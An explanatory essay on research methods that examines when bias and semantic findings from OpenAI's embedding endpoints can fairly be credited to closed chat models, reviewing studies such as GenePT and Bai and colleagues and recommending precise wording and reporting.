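How much this matters depends on the question. Neelakantan and colleagues classified film reviews by whether each was closer to the vector for "positive" or "negative", and were right 88.1% of the time. Replacing the single words with short sentences describing a positive or negative film review raised accuracy only to 89.1%, so the bare words worked almost as well for this broad distinction. In finer comparisons, such as whether a cat is closer to a dog or a cow, a much smaller error can change the answer.

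A sentence can make clear which sense of a word is meant, but it also adds other content. In "The bank raised its interest rates", "bank" clearly has its financial sense, but the sentence's vector also represents interest rates and the fact that they went up.

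## When may a finding from an endpoint be credited to a chat model?

Suppose a researcher embeds short descriptions of occupations with text-embedding-3-large, runs the usual controls, and finds that nursing lies closer to women and engineering closer to men. The researcher then writes that GPT-6 Astra associates nursing with women. That sentence combines four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

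| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can the endpoint supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors place nursing closer to women | Distances that hold up against shuffled labels and other phrasings | Yes |
| The vectors come from text-embedding-3-large | The model name in the request and the response | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra's hidden states have the same arrangement | Hidden states from a stated layer, position and prompt | No |
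| GPT-6 Astra uses that arrangement when it answers | A change to those states that alters the answers as predicted | No |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. GPT-6 Astra's hidden states might arrange occupations differently from the encoder's vectors. Or a middle layer might have the same arrangement while the model recommends people for nursing jobs purely on their qualifications, so the association would exist inside the model but would not explain its recommendations.

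More data from the endpoint cannot make up for this. If the researcher gives the claim about hidden states a 60% chance, and gives the claim about use a 50% chance if the hidden states have the arrangement, the full sentence has at most a 30% chance of being true. Embedding another thousand occupations would make the distances more certain but would not raise that limit. Shared weights or convergence could raise it, but OpenAI has not disclosed the encoder's starting weights, and convergence supports coarse groupings at best.

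### Which model did the published studies call?

*Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3* compares an encoder with people. Its human data come from 768 students and 6,646 lexical decision tasks, in which a person sees one word, the prime, and then decides whether a second string of letters is a real word. People usually recognise "lemon" faster after a related prime, and psychologists explain this by saying the prime has already partly activated the meaning of "lemon".

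For the comparison with GPT-3, the study obtained vectors from text-embedding-ada-002 and defined semantic activation as the cosine distance between the prime's vector and the target's. The methods section gives the encoder's name, its 1,536 dimensions and the use of default settings, so readers can tell what the study measured. But it also calls the encoder GPT-3's most recent engine for capturing the similarity of words. That description follows OpenAI's naming, but the company has not documented this encoder's origin. One analysis added four older encoders from OpenAI's first series, which did start from GPT-3, so the GPT-3 label fits them better.

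The word "activation" is harder to justify. In the human task, the prime changes how fast a person processes the target. When an endpoint encodes the two words separately, the prime cannot affect the target. To test for priming in a generative model, a researcher could compare the probability it assigns to "lemon" after a related word and after an unrelated one. The cosine distances support a narrower conclusion, that overlap in meaning predicts similarity in text-embedding-ada-002 better than it predicts priming in people.

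In biology, a similar attribution has passed from one paper to another. Chen and Zou (2024), in *Simple and effective embedding model for single-cell biology built from ChatGPT*, introduced GenePT, which represents each gene by an embedding of its written description. In the abstract, they call these "ChatGPT embeddings" and say they generated them with GPT-3.5. Gan and Li (2025), in *Small, open-source text-embedding models as substitutes to OpenAI models for gene analysis*, downloaded GenePT's published vectors and identified their source as text-embedding-ada-002. A later benchmark, *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, refers to the "ChatGPT ada-002 embedding model", a name that combines two separate products.

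The wording doesn't affect GenePT's usefulness, since a classifier's performance depends on the quality of its vectors. But the wording does suggest that the method works because ChatGPT knows about genes, and Gan and Li's results count against that explanation. Gan and Li replaced OpenAI's vectors with those of ten open encoders, none larger than 55 million parameters, and repeated four of GenePT's tasks, such as telling apart two kinds of transcription factor (proteins that switch genes on and off).

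With logistic regression, a standard classifier, OpenAI's vectors ranked third, eleventh, sixth and eleventh out of eleven on the four tasks. Two of the small encoders beat them on every task. When Gan and Li tuned the classifier's settings, OpenAI's vectors had the lowest average. The exact ranks are unreliable because the smallest task has only 149 genes, which leaves about 15 for each test. Still, *GenePT Revisited*, which changed only the encoder, also found that newer encoders did better than text-embedding-ada-002, by 1% to 17%. The most likely explanation is that the gene descriptions already contain most of the useful information and that any competent encoder makes it accessible.

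Gan and Li correctly credit the vectors to OpenAI's text-embedding service throughout. They compare the small encoders' sizes with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 "for context", but those figures don't indicate the size of text-embedding-ada-002.

A paper can credit a finding correctly in a few words. *A novel method for quantitative analysis of subjective experience reports* analyses people's accounts of psychedelic visual experiences. It names text-embedding-ada-002, gives the vector length, and dates its requests to July 10–23, 2023. It uses the vectors to compare what people wrote, so it needs no claim about a chat model. *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* names text-embedding-3-large in its methods section as one of four encoders that it used to compare a story with people's recollections of it, although the title alone might suggest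 a misattribution. The similarities describe these texts, and a result that holds for all four encoders is unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's.

### Chat answers and endpoint vectors on the same stereotypes

A stronger design measures the chat model as well as the encoder. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight chat models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They gave each model two names or groups and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the two next to each word. For the names Julia and Ben, with words about weddings and offices, the score is

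bias = (wedding words as a share of Julia's words) + (office words as a share of Ben's words) − 1

If Julia gets five of seven wedding words and two of seven office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped sorting scores 1, and an even split scores 0.

Bai and colleagues wanted to compare GPT-4's scores with the biases in its embeddings, but they had no access to its embeddings, so they used text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large as their "best available proxies". They placed the same words in sentences taken from the prompts, embedded the sentences, and calculated whether one group's vectors lay closer than the other's to those of the stereotyped words. They later ran a smaller version with 210 prompts, in which they set GPT-4 to give its most probable answers. The table shows the correlations, including those from their supplement.

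| Comparison | Prompt by prompt | Averaged by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers and the encoders, main analysis | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4's answers and text-embedding-3-small, smaller version | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4's answers and text-embedding-3-large, smaller version | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| The two encoders with each other, smaller version | 0.58 | 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.36 means the encoders' biases account for about 13% of the variation in GPT-4's scores from prompt to prompt. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual prompts, so the higher figures better show whether stereotypes that are strong in the encoder are also strong in GPT-4's answers. But those figures rest on only 21 stereotypes, and the approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from 0.42 to 0.88. On individual prompts, the two encoders' biases matched each other more closely than either encoder's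 matched GPT-4's.

The study also asked GPT-4 to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4's own word associations predicted these decisions much better than the encoders did. Their AIC, a standard measure of fit where lower is better, was 185, compared with 261 for the small encoder and 265 for the large one. Part of this advantage comes from the study's design, because the decisions involve the same groups and words as the association test. In the main analysis, GPT-4 also did both tasks within one prompt, so it could have followed the associations it had just written.

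Bai and colleagues name the models separately in reporting these results, and they warn in the supplement that they do not know whether GPT-4 and the encoders had the same data and training procedures. Their discussion is less careful. It attributes the gap between the two measures to fine-tuning and to the steps that turn a model's last layer into words, as though the vectors and the answers came from successive stages of one model. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the vectors and the answers came from two different networks.

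Caveats of this kind are easily lost in citation. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Bai and colleagues as showing a "strong correlation" between the association test and embedding-based measures. Bai and colleagues call the correlation of 0.36 moderate and the averaged correlation slightly stronger. The later paper cites the study under an earlier title, and that version may have given other figures. However, its sentence also omits that the embeddings and the answers came from different models.

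Studies of similarity judgements can avoid this issue by not using embeddings. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* asks chat models to rate how similar two concepts are. It compares these ratings with people's ratings, and with a model of human choices in an odd-one-out task, where people pick the picture that least fits with the others. The chat model produces its ratings itself, so there is no need to argue that they are a good proxy for something else. They are evidence about how the model judges similarity when asked, but not about the hidden states behind those judgements.

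### Why agreement with the answers is not enough

An endpoint vector and a chat answer are outputs of different networks. If both show the same stereotype, a common cause can explain the match. Suppose how often words occur together in English text correlates at 0.8 with an encoder's biases and at 0.9 with a chat model's answers. The biases and answers will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 even if nothing else connects them, which is also the figure in Bai and colleagues' main analysis.

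Their supplement includes a test on an open model, Llama3-Chat-8B, which shows that such agreement poorly tracks a model's internal representations. They calculated the bias in the hidden states at each of 32 layers and compared it with the bias in the model's answers. With results averaged by stereotype, the correlation peaked at 0.73 at layer 13 and was only 0.30 at the last layer, which is not statistically significant for 21 stereotypes. Because they identified layer 13 after looking at all the layers, 0.73 is probably somewhat too high.

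In most tests, Llama's hidden states did not correlate significantly with its answers to individual prompts. OpenAI's encoders therefore tracked GPT-4's individual answers better than Llama's hidden states tracked Llama's. But Llama's hidden states are its internal representations, so the encoders cannot be closer to the inside of GPT-4 than those states are to the inside of Llama. Agreement with a model's answers depends heavily on the test, the layer and the amount of noise, so it cannot measure closeness to the model's internal representations.

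*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measures the gap between chat models' answers and their hidden states. It tested eight open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model receives a noun with 16 others and picks the two most closely related to it. Over 313 such trials, the noun appears with every other noun on the list. In the free-association task, the model lists five words it associates with a noun, and does this 126 times per noun. Two nouns count as similar if they lead the model to similar choices or associations.

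The researchers then extracted hidden states for the same nouns at every layer, using four kinds of context, such as a question about the noun's meaning or 50 ordinary sentences that contain it. They correlated the similarities among these hidden states with several other sets of similarities. The figures are averages over all models, layers and contexts.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the hidden states |
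|---|---|
| Hidden states of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, which has one fixed vector per word | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, final layer | 0.11 |

A chat model's answers reveal something about its hidden states, but far from everything, and how much they reveal depends heavily on how the researcher asks. The answers matched the hidden states less well for close neighbours. On average, only one of a noun's five nearest neighbours according to the forced choices was also among its five nearest in the hidden states.

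The forced-choice result limits what an endpoint could show by agreeing with a chat model's answers. If an encoder's similarities agreed perfectly with these models' forced choices, they would correlate with the hidden states at exactly 0.43, because the two sets of similarities would be interchangeable. When the agreement is imperfect, the correlation can be higher or lower. If x stands for the encoder's similarities, y for those in the answers and z for those in the hidden states, the correlation between x and z lies in the range

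r(xz) = r(xy) r(yz) ± √[(1 − r(xy)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

If the encoder's similarities correlate at 0.72 with the answers, and the answers correlate at 0.43 with the hidden states, then the correlation between the encoder's similarities and the hidden states could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.94. This range is only an illustration, because the 0.72 and 0.43 come from different tests on different models. But it shows that two respectable correlations may not even establish whether the third is positive or negative.

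None of these correlations shows that a model uses those representations. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results and suggest modifying or removing particular activations to check whether the model's choices change as predicted. Researchers at Anthropic have run similar tests on Claude.

### Are endpoint vectors the best proxy available?

The use of OpenAI's encoders in real applications is a good reason to study their bias, since a biased encoder may select biased documents, but it does not make them a good guide to GPT-4's hidden states. Bai and colleagues chose these encoders partly because they are used in search and in ChatGPT's retrieval of documents. Their reason is a version of the defence that closed chat models are the ones most people use, so an imperfect view of them is better than none.

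An embedding endpoint can be the best available proxy for a closed chat model's internal representations and still be a poor one. Doctors can estimate a patient's core temperature from a thermometer under the tongue because other doctors have measured both temperatures in many people and know how they differ. No outsider has been able to compare a closed chat model's internal representations with an endpoint's embeddings in this way, so the error could be small or large and could vary by concept.

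Endpoint vectors may not be the best available proxy either. The chat model's own answers are available and are more direct evidence of what it will do. For questions about hidden states, Schiekiera and colleagues' results suggest using the hidden states of other chat models, which correlated with the target model's at 0.74, compared with 0.11 for BERT. These figures are not a fair comparison of chat models with commercial encoders, because BERT is old, the study did not test a contrastively trained encoder, and all eight chat models saw the same prompts, which may have made their states look more alike. When the researchers averaged over ordinary sentences instead of using a prompt about the word, the correlation between chat models fell to 0.57. No such figure exists for an endpoint and a closed chat model.

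Training for chat can also change what a model represents, in ways that an encoder trained for search might not reflect. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to follow human values often fail to represent race internally, and that this leads to stereotyped answers. If this is right, a researcher who found a clear representation of race in an endpoint's vectors and assumed that the chat model had it too would attribute the model's bias to representing race rather than to failing to represent it.

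Researchers can still use a proxy of unknown accuracy to find ideas worth testing. The endpoint is cheap and fast, so they can screen thousands of occupations for unexpected associations and properly test only the most striking ones. A false lead at that stage wastes some time, but it has not been published as a fact about GPT-6 Astra. Researchers should not use the endpoint to rule ideas out, however, because an association missing from the encoder's vectors may still be present in the chat model.

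To test the nursing example, the researcher would first ask the closed chat model itself many times, in varied wording, which of two candidates should take which job. The researcher could also use forced choices, which require few trials for small sets. Schiekiera and colleagues needed about 1.6 million trials per model for 5,000 nouns, but 50 occupations in sets of 16 need only four trials each, or 200 in all. Ten shuffles would take 2,000 trials and give a more stable result.

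Next, the researcher would take several open-weight chat models from different developers and choose the prompts, layers and token positions before looking at the results. If the hidden states for "nurse" are closer to those for "woman" than to those for "man", the researcher can weaken that association inside the model and repeat the hiring questions. A change in the recommendations would show that the model uses the association. If the recommendations stay the same, the association the endpoint suggested may be present in the open models without explaining their choices.

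*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how people and language models form concepts. Its analysis needs access to the models' own embeddings, so it leaves out GPT-5 and Claude and studies more than 40 open models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. It examines both token embeddings and hidden states, so it can separate what a model stores about an isolated word from what context adds. Because it covers only open models, its results are not direct evidence about the most capable closed models.

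The nursing example has the same problem. An association that several open models use in the same way probably occurs in many chat models, but GPT-6 Astra is larger, newer and differently trained, so it may be an exception. Matched pairs of open models could at least show how large the risk of error is. A researcher could take 20 encoders and the chat models from the same developers, and count how often a property of the encoder's vectors also appears in the chat model's hidden states. Crediting a similar finding to a closed model would be reasonable if the property appeared in both models in 19 pairs, but little better than a coin toss if it did so in 11. The rate would probably differ between broad categories and fine distinctions, so the count would have to be repeated for each kind of property.

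### How to word the claim

A claim should name what the researcher measured. The table gives suitable wordings for a hypothetical finding that a set of vectors orders 50 animals by size.

| Claim about | Suitable wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder | "In text-embedding-3-large's vectors, these 50 animals are ordered roughly by size." | Vectors from that encoder, several phrasings and a comparison with shuffled labels |
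| Language | "English text contains enough information to order these animals roughly by size." | The same result from unrelated encoders, and preferably from simple word counts |
| The chat model's answers | "GPT-6 Astra orders these animals by size when asked which of two is larger." | Repeated answers from that model to varied prompts |
| The chat model's hidden states | "At layer 16, Llama-3-8B's hidden states for these animals are ordered by size." | Hidden states from that layer, for stated prompts and positions |
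| The chat model's use of them | "Llama-3-8B relies on this ordering when it compares animals." | An intervention on the hidden states that changes the comparisons as predicted |

The wording about language is often the one researchers need. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) treats sentence embeddings as an instrument for measuring texts and explicitly makes no stronger claim about what the spatial relations are. Such an instrument can be useful even if it provides no information about a person's mind or a chat model's internal representations.

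"GPT" alone is too vague for any of these claims, because it covers dozens of chat models and many readers will take it to include OpenAI's encoders. "The LLM" is worse when a study uses both a chat model and an encoder. Many encoders are technically large language models, so a sentence like "the LLM places nurses near women" can be true of the encoder while readers take it to be about the chat model.

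### What a paper should report

*Through the Looking Glass*, a review of research that compares language models with human behaviour, asks researchers to report which representation they extracted, which layer or pooling rule they used, and why that representation suits their question. It notes that a concept's representation may differ between a dedicated embedding model and a generative model's hidden states. Researchers who use closed endpoints cannot report the layer, so they should report everything they control.

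The first step is to name the exact encoder, because a label such as "GenePT embeddings" can refer to more than one set of vectors. Gan and Li used a set from text-embedding-ada-002, whereas *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development* describes GenePT's vectors as coming from text-embedding-3-large. That study gives their length as 3,072 numbers, but its models use gene vectors of 256. Anyone repeating such an analysis needs to know both lengths and how to get from one to the other.

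The paper should also give the dates of the requests, because a provider may change or withdraw a model. For example, customers can no longer repeat the chat-model half of Bai and colleagues' comparison because GPT-4 has been shut down. They deposited GPT-4's answers in a public repository, so others can still reanalyse them. Researchers should save endpoint vectors so that those can be reanalysed too.

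The input text and any task setting matter as much as the model, because either can change the vector. If the study also questions a chat model, readers need that model's name and version, the full prompts, the number of repetitions, and the temperature (which controls how much its answers vary).

All of this fits into two or three sentences. For the animal example, they might read: "On 3 June 2026, we sent 50 sentences of the form 'This text is about the elephant' to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and received vectors of 3,072 numbers, the default length. The endpoint offers no task setting. Our results describe only this encoder, and we did not examine any chat model."
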